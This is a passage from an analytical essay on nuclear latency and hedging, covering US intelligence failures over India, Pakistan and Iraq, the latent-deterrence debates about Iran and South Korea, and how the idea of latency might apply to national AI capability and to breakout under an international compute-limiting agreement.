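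The official post-mortem criticized the August estimate for "waffling judgments" and argued that its own findings supported odds of 60 to 40 in favor of a test. That is harsh criticism when the estimate's "roughly even" was only ten points lower. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who claims a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a large number of such forecasts would show which. "Roughly even" may also have been fair when the estimate was written. The historian George Perkovich thinks Prime Minister Indira Gandhi formally approved the final preparations a month later, in September 1972.

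The agencies did much worse after that. *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test*, a 1974 review by the Intelligence Community Staff, found that reporting on the subject fell off in the 20 months before the explosion. In the spring of 1973 John Pinajian, who represented the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission in India, began to suspect a test, partly because Indian nuclear officials kept him out of their main research center, whose director was helping to run the secret project. Few people followed up his suspicion, and in January 1974 the American embassy reported that India's economic problems had made an early test less likely than in previous years. American satellites had apparently photographed the desert, but nobody asked the photo analysts to examine the pictures.

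The agencies failed mainly because they collected too little intelligence and paid too little attention. State Department analysts had warned in January 1972 that India could probably hide its preparations because the United States was making only a modest effort to find them. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger cared little about the spread of nuclear weapons, and the reviewers thought this may have been why the agencies lacked urgency.

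After India's nuclear test, the analysts made the opposite mistake. In August 1974 they thought India would probably start a secret program to make a few weapons, but its government did not make the basic decision to produce them until the 1980s. The test removed any doubt about India's capability but misled outsiders about what India would do next.

### The 1998 tests and the Jeremiah review

In late 1995 American satellites detected Indian preparations for another nuclear test at Pokhran, and American diplomats protested. Many observers credit the protest with stopping the test, although the National Security Archive suggests that Prime Minister Narasimha Rao was not going to go ahead anyway. Indian officials may also have learned from the protest what the satellites could see.

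The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party, came to power in India in March 1998 after promising in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) reports that Indian leaders then told American officials they were reviewing the country's whole security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty. On April 13 the CIA issued a paper on the new government that barely discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent. India conducted nuclear tests on May 11 and 13. The CIA's director, George Tenet, later said, "We did not get it right. Period" (*Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, 1998).

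Tenet had asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report is still classified, but he described its findings at a press conference that June. He thought American officials had assumed that the BJP would behave like a Western party, which may drop a campaign promise once in office. They also could not see why India would give up the economic benefits of not testing. In this error, called mirror-imaging, analysts predict what another government will do by imagining what their own would do in its place. The Americans also overlooked that the BJP had reason to hurry, because its previous government had lasted only 13 days.

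Jeremiah blamed the American intelligence failure and India's secrecy about equally. Indian officials had avoided the kinds of preparation that American satellites had detected before. So few people knew of the plan that some of those who reassured the Americans may have believed what they were saying. The American agencies also collected far more satellite images than their analysts could study, and before the test one analyst had been regularly assigned to the site. When Jeremiah's team put ten analysts on the problem for five days, they could piece together signs that something might be happening, but similar activity had been going on at the site for years.

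He recommended that the agencies bring in outside experts when a country changes government, have someone argue against the prevailing view, coordinate their collection, and hire and train more people to interpret what they collect. Most of this is sensible management, but outside experts might not have helped in 1998. Best quotes a respected scholar who wrote after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonize the United States by "going openly nuclear".

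Analysts had reasons not to take the manifesto's promise of nuclear weapons literally. Every major Indian party wanted to keep the nuclear option, the new prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, was seen as a moderate, and an agency that believed every campaign promise would raise a lot of false alarms. But even if the agencies doubted the promise, it was a good reason to check Pokhran more often, since they were checking it regularly but not constantly. Even then, Jeremiah doubted that a warning would have allowed the United States to stop the tests.

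### Pakistan: knowing and not acting

American agencies knew a lot about Pakistan's program in the 1980s. By mid-1981 State Department analysts thought Pakistan could probably make a workable device, although its enrichment plant at Kahuta was unlikely to produce enough material for a test before 1983. In 1982 the Americans found Pakistani agents trying to buy metal hemispheres for a bomb. President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* recounts that Zia said the information "must be true" and then denied everything. Walters concluded that Zia either did not know the facts or was a superb and patriotic liar.

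By December Secretary of State George Shultz had concluded that Zia was breaking his assurances, and he told Reagan the evidence was "overwhelming". But the United States was sending weapons through Pakistan to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and American law made aid to Pakistan conditional on its nuclear conduct. Officials feared that if Pakistan told them the truth, they would have to stop the aid.

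In September 1984 Reagan tried to set a limit on Pakistan's uranium enrichment. He wrote to Zia that enriching above 5 percent would have the same significance as the other steps he had warned against. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the U.S. arms control agency, had wanted an explicit threat to cut off aid, but the letter did not contain one, according to *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015). Zia replied that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device and did not mention the 5 percent limit. In 1986 Adelman wrote that Zia had "lied to us again" about the limit.

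Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which allowed aid to continue if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not *possess* a nuclear device. Some senators had wanted him to certify that Pakistan was not developing one either. The weaker wording put the threshold at a finished bomb, so Pakistan could come very close to building one without losing aid. Reagan made the certification in October 1986, when intelligence reports were describing dramatic progress towards a weapon, according to a contemporary newspaper article, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*.

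The policy also affected analysts. Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst who worked on the arrest of Pakistani smugglers in 1987, says in an account reported by Dawn that officials running the Afghan war tried to undercut his testimony to Congress and get him fired. After a court convicted the smugglers, Reagan invoked a law that penalized such smuggling, then immediately waived the penalty. The United States cut off aid in 1990, soon after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, days after India did.

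Better intelligence would have made little difference in this case. Anyone who relied on the U.S. president's certifications would have thought Pakistan was further from a bomb than his advisers did. An outsider who judges a state by other governments' statements has to ask what those governments would lose by telling the truth.

### Iraq: wrong in both directions

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly tried several ways of enriching uranium. The largest effort used calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned as inefficient. Western agencies missed them until after the 1991 Gulf War, when a defector and UN inspectors exposed the program. In 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq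 had also begun a crash effort to make one bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Outsiders learned of this only in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan.

Before 1991, intelligence services failed to collect enough information about Iraq's nuclear program, partly because Iraq deceived them. Mirror-imaging probably contributed too, since few analysts expected a country in the 1980s to choose a uranium enrichment method that American engineers considered obsolete.

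In October 2002 the American agencies made the opposite mistake, judging that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Their main physical evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for conventional rockets, and the State Department's intelligence office rejected the view that Iraq had clearly restarted the program. In March 2003, the month the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, the IAEA reported that its inspectors had found no sign that the program had restarted.

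The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended Iraq's nuclear program in 1991. The group found no concerted effort to restart the program and concluded that the skills of Iraq's nuclear scientists had decayed. Iraq was therefore further from a bomb in 2003 than in 1991, though many governments believed it was closer.

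The group concluded that Saddam could get rid of UN sanctions only by convincing the world that he had given up his banned weapons. But he had fought Iran for eight years and wanted its leaders to suspect that he still had some. He also hoped to rebuild his weapons programs once the sanctions ended. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about showing Iran his weakness than about the American reaction to his refusal to let inspectors back.

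A state can maintain ambiguity without having a weapons program. Iraq's past deception and incomplete cooperation with inspectors made even its true statements hard to believe. It had secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991, so it later struggled to prove that they were gone. Some of Saddam's generals were surprised when he told them, shortly before the invasion, that Iraq had no such weapons. Until then, a foreign spy among them could have reported in good faith that it did.

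Iraq is an imperfect example of a nuclear bluff, however. Its government officially denied having banned weapons, and Iran had more reason to fear the chemical weapons that Iraq had used against it than an Iraqi atomic bomb. Saddam also gained very little from the ambiguity, which may have helped deter Iran but also helped convince the United States that he was dangerous.

Accounts still differ on whether policy pressure distorted the 2002 estimate. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's banned weapons. It blamed poor collection, bad analysis, and a failure to tell policymakers how much those judgments rested on assumptions. It found no case of officials forcing analysts to change a judgment, but it acknowledged that the atmosphere did not encourage doubt. The National Security Archive is harsher and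 says that White House concerns encouraged the agencies to cherry-pick raw information. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because analysts who know which answer is welcome can lean towards it without being ordered to. The agencies had also missed Iraq's real program before 1991 and did not want to miss another.

### Were the estimates usually too high?

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published a study of American nuclear estimates in 2014. In an early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), they examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch writes in *Weapons grade* that in 2010 Montgomery counted nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

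Researchers mainly blamed policy for the misjudgments, though they also found cultural, organizational and institutional biases. In 2010, Montgomery gave North Korea as an example. American warnings about a secret enrichment program there had become more ominous as relations worsened in the early 2000s, and he considered them dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant, which it said had 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea had clearly been pursuing enrichment, so whether an estimate is judged too high can depend on when it is checked. The earlier warnings may still have exaggerated how far the program had advanced.

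Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates during the Cold War were correct well over 90 percent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. He regards Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the scholars counted. Montgomery and Mount studied only states that are thought to have sought the bomb, so their study leaves out correct judgments about states that never did. They also appear to have given each country an overall verdict, whereas Bollfrass counted separate estimates. If an agency produced 20 accurate reports on a country and one famous exaggeration, the two methods could easily score the agency differently. Neither result supports a simple rule for adjusting future estimates up or down.

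Miller (2021) looked at a narrower question, how well American agencies judged other countries' *intentions* to acquire nuclear weapons between 1957 and 1966. Close to 80 percent of the testable assessments were correct, but the quality changed sharply. The table uses counts from the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*:

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable assessments | 43 | 156 |
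| Correct | 49% | 87% |
| Score for always predicting restraint | 58% | 64% |
| Forecasts worded as certain that came true | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |

In the late 1950s the agencies would have been more accurate if they had always predicted that a country would not seek nuclear weapons. They wrongly expected several allies, including Canada, Italy and the Netherlands, to seek them. By the 1960s the agencies were much more accurate than that rule, so they had not improved just by predicting "no" more often. Miller credits learning from the early failures. New satellites are a less likely explanation, because the countries they photographed were mostly not the ones where the estimates improved.

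Intelligence agencies can have a high accuracy rate and still miss something serious. Miller classes 82 percent of the assessments of Israel as correct, although for most of those years the agencies did not know about the plutonium plant at Dimona. About a fifth of all assessments were too vague to test, because analysts had written that a country "could" or "might" want the bomb.

Bollfrass's other findings are more useful for judging latent states. The agencies made more mistakes about large and complex programs, and about programs that produced nuclear energy. Stricter IAEA inspections tended to make intelligence estimates more accurate. Analysts also learned a lot from formal diplomatic commitments, especially from the restrictions governments refused to accept. A refusal can show which options a government wants to keep, though it doesn't prove that the government plans to build weapons.

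Some evidence suggests that officials are too sure of their judgments in general. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. He found that they were overconfident and too often judged untrue claims to be true. These were individual judgments, though, and many more people contribute to a national estimate.

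### The successes that nobody investigates

Bollfrass points out that legislative inquiries and journalists expose intelligence failures and pay little attention to ordinary competence. Iraq led to a commission, but governments don't set up commissions when their analysts correctly judge that Norway will not build a bomb. Some errors escape attention too. *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts*, a CIA text on analytic mistakes, notes that the public hears little when analysts fail to foresee something good, so an agency that misses a government's quiet decision to give up its weapons work will rarely face a hearing.

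A successful warning can also look like a mistake. If the American protest did stop India from testing in 1995, the analysts' warning succeeded, but a scholar who compared forecasts with outcomes without knowing about the protest would count it as a false alarm. Agencies have good reasons to keep their successes secret, particularly if the source is still in place.

Taiwan is the best-known intelligence success. In the 1970s, the United States pressed it to stop suspicious nuclear work, but some of the work resumed. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was secretly reporting to the CIA. In January 1988 he left for the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor and end the weapons-related work.

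The United States could act against Taiwan's nuclear program without knowing whether Taiwan's leaders had finally decided to build a bomb, because it had evidence of the work and Taiwan's government relied on it for security. It had similar evidence against Pakistan, which also wanted American weapons and money, but it needed Zia's help in Afghanistan.

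## Does staying near the threshold pay?

American pressure ended Taiwan's weapons-related work, but other governments have tried to use such work as leverage with stronger countries. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and said that whether it did so therefore depended mostly on others. Yugoslavia had no bomb, but it had reactors and a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade.

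A state in this position can hope to deter an attack, bargain with a rival, or press an ally for more protection. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the theory chapter of Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms*, describes three ways to deter an enemy without a bomb. One is "deterrence by proliferation", in which the state threatens only to acquire nuclear weapons. Nasser did this in 1961, when he said Egypt would get them at any cost if Israel did. Another is "deterrence by delayed attack", in which the state threatens to build a bomb after a war starts and then use it. An enemy of Japan would have to consider that a long war might end with Japan doing this.

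"Deterrence by doubt" relies on a state being so close to a bomb that others cannot rule out that it has one. Before the ground campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device on his troops, but the coalition still attacked.

The main weakness of these threats is that they take time to carry out. An attacker may win the war or destroy the plants before the state can finish a bomb, and the leader who ordered the attack may have left office by then. Building the bomb would also hurt the state itself, and it can carry out the threat only once.

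### A threat and a promise

Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, asks when a weaker state can use latency to force concessions from a superpower. Some states have succeeded, but many have failed. He argues that the state must make a believable threat to build the bomb if it is refused, and a believable promise not to build it if it gets what it wants. A state with little nuclear technology cannot make the threat believable. A state very close to a bomb can, but the superpower may doubt that it will stop once it has its concession.

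*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) calls the middle range a "sweet spot". According to New Books Network's summary of *Leveraging Latency*, the sweet spot's boundaries align with the ability to produce fissile material. Volpe tests the argument on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

A simple calculation shows why more capability can bring less influence. Suppose a rival would gain B by attacking the state or refusing its demand, and would lose C if the state built a bomb. Let p be the chance of a bomb, in the rival's view, if the rival goes ahead, and q the chance if it holds back. The rival has reason to hold back only if:

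(p − q) × C > B

With invented figures, the difference between p and q might change like this:

| How the rival sees the state | p | q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has little nuclear technology | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| It can make fissile material and seems content without a bomb | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| It is weeks from a bomb and probably wants one | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| The same, but bombing would probably stop it | 30% | 70% | −40 points |

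In the last row the state's capability has become a reason to attack it.

Fuhrmann agrees that the promise matters, but he thinks a state can keep it believable even when it is close to a bomb. He sets three conditions for success. The state needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant that its rivals know about, which shortens the delay before it could have a bomb. The stakes must be high, because nobody would believe that Japan would build a bomb over a minor incident, such as the Russian military planes that briefly entered its airspace in 2006. The state must also show restraint, meaning that it has not firmly decided to build a bomb and convinces others of this. It can do so by joining and complying with the NPT and by avoiding explosives work that only a weapon needs.

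Restraint weakens deterrence by doubt, because a state that convinces its rivals it is peaceful also convinces them it is unarmed. But a threat to build the bomb works only if the state shows restraint, because a rival that expects the state to build it anyway gains nothing by holding back.

Volpe answers that reassurance becomes too difficult once a state has produced fissile material. Japan doesn't fit this explanation well, since it has tonnes of plutonium and hardly anyone thinks it is racing to build a bomb. Volpe and Fuhrmann are also explaining different things. Volpe's state wants a concession, so the other side has to give something up and then trust that the same threat won't return. Being left alone, which is mostly what Fuhrmann's state wants, is easier to ask for.

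### What the statistics show

In 2015 Fuhrmann and Tkach found that latent states were less likely than others to be targets in military disputes. Two years later, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark tested whether having enrichment or reprocessing plants was associated with a range of military and bargaining outcomes. They concluded instead that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". In their data, latent states were no less likely to be targets of violent disputes, and were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

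Neither result is easy to interpret, because governments don't acquire these plants at random. A country with dangerous neighbors has more reason to want a bomb option, and its neighbors would probably threaten it with or without a plant. This makes latency look more harmful than it is. A rich country with a powerful ally, such as the Netherlands, may build a plant for commercial reasons and live in peace for reasons unrelated to the plant, which makes latency look more useful than it is.

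Fuhrmann tried to reduce this problem in his book. He studied how relations between pairs of rival countries changed after one of them acquired enrichment or reprocessing between 1946 and 2010. He measured relations by how similarly the two rivals voted at the United Nations. He matched or weighted the pairs to make them comparable, then compared the changes in their relations over time, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the pairs, such as a long-standing hatred.

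The rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar for at least the first six years when the newly latent state had a restrained program, and 10 to 32 percent less similar when it was racing for a bomb. *Reaping Rewards*, the statistical chapter of Fuhrmann's book (2024), also examines fatal disputes, crises and American troop deployments. Latent states with restrained programs had fewer crises, and those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops.

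This is better evidence than a plain comparison of latent and non-latent states, but it still rests on the assumption that the pairs would have changed in similar ways if nobody had built a plant. A new threat could break that assumption by leading a country both to build a plant and to vote differently. Restraint is even harder to treat as a cause, because improving relations with a rival give a government less reason to race for a bomb.

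The sample is also small. In a note on the book, Lodgaard counts ten states that built weapons, 13 that stopped at laboratory-scale work, and ten that could make enough material for at least one bomb but did not build one.

The contrast between restrained and racing programs is more convincing than the size of either effect. It may also help explain why Mehta and Whitlark found no deterrence, since averaging over both kinds could hide a benefit that only one brings.

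### What hedgers are waiting for

In his 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb*, the political scientist Vipin Narang divides hedgers into three types. Technical hedgers have a foundation for a bomb, usually from civilian work, but no pressing reason to pursue one. Insurance hedgers, such as Japan and West Germany, have a powerful ally and want an alternative in case it abandons them. Hard hedgers deliberately put together many parts of a weapons program but stop before finishing it.

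*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* lists Narang's four criteria for a hard hedger: the state can produce weapons-grade material, has done theoretical work on weapons, has done practical work on delivery systems, and has a mainstream debate about seeking the bomb. Iran met all four between 2023 and 2025.

In Narang's theory, threats, allies and domestic politics move a state from one type to another. A technical hedger that faces a serious threat will look to its ally, if it has one, and insure itself against the ally's departure. Without an ally, it is likely to become a hard hedger for as long as its politicians disagree about the bomb, as those in Sweden's governing party did in the 1950s. Once they agree to build it, the state stops hedging. It can then sprint openly if nobody can stop it, shelter behind a great power that will overlook the work, as Pakistan did in the 1980s,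 or hide, as Iraq did.

The theory is useful because it focuses on things outsiders can observe, such as alliances and party splits. It is less useful for predicting timing, since a domestic consensus may be obvious only after a government has acted on it.

### South Korea and its ally

South Korea has aimed its hedging as much at the United States as at North Korea. It started a weapons program in the early 1970s, after North Korea had tried to assassinate President Park Chung Hee, among other provocations, and the United States had withdrawn an army division. It also tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Fuhrmann describes the plant as strictly civilian, but South Korea's weapons program casts doubt on that description.

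The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wanted to make it "indelibly clear" to South Korea that the deal would put the entire security and political relationship at risk. South Korea dropped the deal in 1976. South Korea had a reason to hedge because it relied on America, but that reliance also gave Washington the means to stop it. The episode did not clearly bring South Korea more protection either, because President Carter announced the next year that he would withdraw American ground troops, though he later suspended the plan.

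A more recent attempt went better. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. In April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration, in which South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT and gained a larger part in discussions of American nuclear planning. The United States had its own reasons to respond to North Korea, so Yoon's remark may not fully explain the declaration. But if it did help, South Korea gained something without the enrichment or reprocessing plant that Fuhrmann's theory treats as necessary.

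Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, writes that South Korea has done only laboratory-scale work on enrichment and reprocessing and could not make enough material for a bomb. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States requires American consent to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material. South Korean supporters of larger plants argue that the country needs a secure fuel supply and a way to deal with its spent fuel. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

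Such plants would give South Korea some of what Fuhrmann says it lacks. They would be of little use for threatening Washington while the alliance lasts, because South Korea would need American cooperation to run them. Their main value would be as insurance against the alliance collapsing, since American consent would then matter much less and South Korea would already have the plants and the people.

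A country's threat to build the bomb also works on an ally only if the ally doesn't want it to have one. Fuhrmann notes that President Trump has previously endorsed a Japanese bomb. If that became American policy, Japan and South Korea would lose their leverage over Washington, though they might still deter China or North Korea.

### What hedging costs

Even a successful hedger may wait a long time for any benefit. Fuhrmann reports that only seven of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuge enrichment succeeded. They took an average of ten years to open a first demonstration plant and 15 to open a large one. During that time, a state can attract suspicion and sanctions while having little to threaten anyone with. It may undo some of this damage by accepting limits on the program in exchange for sanctions relief, as Iran did in 2015.

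Rivals may respond with programs of their own. *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril* (Brewer, 2026) cites Saudi Arabia's interest in enrichment as an example of Iran's influence. Fuhrmann finds that a restrained latent state can discourage a rival from arming, because the rival knows it would lose its advantage if both armed. But this depends on whom the rival fears. South Korea's restraint could do little to stop North Korea, which was mainly worried about the United States.

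The gravest risk is preventive attack, in which a rival bombs the program before it can produce a weapon. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered attacking another's nuclear plants. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann describes such attacks as relatively rare.

He argues that an advanced program should be a less tempting target because its plants are scattered and some may be secret, bombing a working plant could spread radioactive material, and scientists can rebuild what they already understand. In 2007, by contrast, Israel destroyed a single site in Syria that it was confident contained the country's whole program. These are good reasons to expect that bombing an advanced program will fail to end it, but they are less likely to deter a government that would be satisfied with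 a delay of a few years.

### Two readings of Iran

Iran has tried to use its nuclear program both to bargain and to deter. It won sanctions relief in the 2015 deal, when it was still months from having enough material for a bomb. After the United States left the deal, Iran moved much closer to the threshold, probably in part to press Washington to return, according to the online defense magazine War on the Rocks. Iran got no new deal. These outcomes support Volpe's argument only modestly, because the American government had also changed.

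Deterrence seemed to work for a time. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Brewer's study of Iran during the regional war that began in October 2023, describes early American caution. The United States twice held back from formally censuring Iran at the IAEA, in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared Iran would expand its program. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said the country had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules.

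In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. The officer responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites then warned that Iran might reconsider its policy on nuclear weapons if Israel attacked the sites. Israel destroyed air defenses near one site but did not strike the site itself, and Iranian officials may have concluded that the warning had worked.

By the end of October 2024, Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and destroyed Iran's best air defenses. Iranian officials had more to fear, but they made fewer public threats to build a bomb. Brewer infers that they thought such threats might provoke an attack. Meanwhile, Iranian scientists had quietly begun computer modeling, metallurgy and explosives work that could shorten the time needed to build a weapon. By early 2025 they were reportedly looking at ways to make a crude device.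 This work became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June.

One reading is that hedging invited the attack on Iran. Brewer finds that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. The Greek think tank ELIAMEP argues that Iran's nearness to a weapon became the justification for striking the country.

Many Iranians draw the opposite lesson, that Iran's mistake was to stop short of building a bomb. Zimmt (2026), in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s he would support building one. A month earlier, 71 members of parliament had called for nuclear weapons. Supporters of this view point to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, and to Iraq and Libya, which had none and whose governments fell.

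The second reading compares Iran with a country that has already finished its bomb, but Iran would first have had to build one without its enemies noticing or intervening. Zimmt thinks Iran's leader held back before June 2025 because he feared that a breakout would lead to war with Israel and the United States. In his regret, Shamkhani also overlooks that Iran had a secret plan for five weapons by the early 2000s and abandoned it under pressure. North Korea had a better chance of surviving while it built its bomb, because it could shell Seoul if attacked. For a long time, Hezbollah and Iran's missiles gave Iran similar protection. Israel attacked the nuclear program only after weakening both, which suggests that they had done more than the program itself to deter an attack.

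Iran is a difficult case for Fuhrmann. Brewer argues that it arguably met all three of his conditions and should have been able to deter an attack. Two months before the first strikes, Fuhrmann had written that Iran's position was weak because some American and Israeli officials believed it was bent on building a bomb. That was a fair warning, but it makes restraint depend on what rivals believe, so almost any later failure could count as a failure to reassure them. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work*, Fuhrmann (2026) still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan the best placed to benefit. All three also have American protection, so they are among the states that need latent deterrence least.

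Iranians are still debating the value of nuclear weapons. Zimmt describes skeptics who point out that Israel's nuclear weapons did not prevent Iran's missile attacks in 2024, though he warns that some officials may voice doubts to hide an intention to build a bomb. Others in Tehran now consider control of the Strait of Hormuz, which brings influence over the world's energy market, more valuable than the nuclear option.

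Zimmt wants Israel and the United States to convince Iran's leaders that trying to build a bomb would endanger their government. But Iran's leaders have little reason to hold back unless they also believe a promise that doing so would spare them another attack, and Israel and the United States have already attacked Iran twice while it had no bomb.

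## What would AI latency consist of, and how could it be measured?

Iran's option to build a bomb required uranium, centrifuges and people who knew how to use them. A state that wanted a comparable option in AI would need chips, electricity, data and researchers. How much of each would depend on what the option was for.

"AI latency" can mean the ability to build a fallback, a model that would replace foreign ones if a country lost access to them. It can also mean the ability to advance quickly under an agreement that limits AI, which some writers on such agreements call breakout. Any government could work on a fallback today, but breakout remains hypothetical until such an agreement exists.

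### A fallback for Europe

*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes a fallback version of latency, in which Europe could quickly build a "good enough" model if a crisis cut off its access to foreign ones. Ward-Jackson and McBride think Europe cannot afford to compete with the best American and Chinese models, but would have no backup if it only bought them. They cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take ten years.

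Their plan has five elements:

- A permanent lab would adapt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It would also practice distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. Singapore already runs a state-backed program of this kind, SEA-LION.
- Governments would pay for specialized data sets and shared computing centers on their own soil.
- Europe would develop people who understand every stage of building a model, so that the knowledge did not sit only with foreign suppliers.
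- Public agencies would commit to buying some open-source technology and would routinely practice switching from one model to another.
- The participating countries would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions, so that they did not waste the crisis arguing about it.

Ward-Jackson and McBride take Japan as their clearest example of latency and credit it with the industrial depth for rapid weaponization, which is more than the evidence supports. More importantly, the comparison with Europe is loose. Japan's plutonium worries its neighbors because Japan has promised not to build the weapons it could be used for. Europe has made no such promise about AI, so it could announce the whole plan. It probably should, because a supplier has less reason to cut off a customer who can manage without it. The proposal is about resilience, and is closer to a backup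 against lost supply than to a nuclear hedge.

A government can also measure its own fallback fairly easily, because it owns the fallback and wants to know how well it works. It could tell a ministry to stop using its American model for a week and see what stops working.

### Breakout under an agreement

Measuring breakout is much harder. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the kind of agreement a state might break out of. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt frontier AI development. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an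 Nvidia chip widely used for AI, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms.

Under such an agreement, a state could obey every rule and still have the chips and staff to train a forbidden model within months of deciding to. It could also hide some of these resources. In either case, its latency would be the time between deciding to train the model and having a working one.

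### The ingredients

The table gives rough judgments about what a state would need:

| Ingredient | How visible is it? | How long does it take to acquire? | How fast does it lose value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Very, in large numbers | Months to buy, probably many years to learn to make | Steadily, as rivals install more and better ones |
| Power and buildings | Very | 4 to 12 months for the fastest sites | Slowly |
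| Weights | Hardly at all | Months to train, hours to copy | Within months, unless everyone has paused |
| Data | Slightly | Months or years to collect and clean, much less to copy | Slowly |
| Skilled people | Partly | Years | Gradually, once they stop practicing |
| Algorithms | Hardly at all | Unpredictable to discover, quick to copy | When someone finds a better one |

Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Scher and colleagues point out that the chips are expensive and specialized, that frontier development needs thousands of them, and that few companies make them. Governments could therefore trace sales and look for sites that use suspicious amounts of electricity. It is less clear how long a country without access to those companies would need to make its own chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists this among about 400 questions that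 still need research.

Enriched uranium will be just as useful in ten years, but a fixed stock of chips becomes less useful as rivals add more. If the world's compute doubled every six months, a state that stopped buying chips would, after one year, have a quarter of the compute of a formerly equal rival that kept pace with that growth.

Data centers can be built quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data center is 12 months, and that the fastest frontier facility so far took about four. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so such a site would be hard to hide. Finke uses the four-month figure much as nuclear analysts use warning time. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips and started building, members would need time to withdraw before it finished.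 Finke therefore recommends a notice period of four months, slightly longer than the NPT's ninety days.

Model weights have no nuclear equivalent, because inspectors in Japan can notice if a few kilograms of plutonium are missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. How long a copy stays useful depends on how quickly others advance. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. When the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026, it was 64 days behind. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, though still the best open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a country that relied on such a model as a fallback would have to keep replacing it. If a pause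 froze the frontier, copies of the frontier weights would not fall behind.

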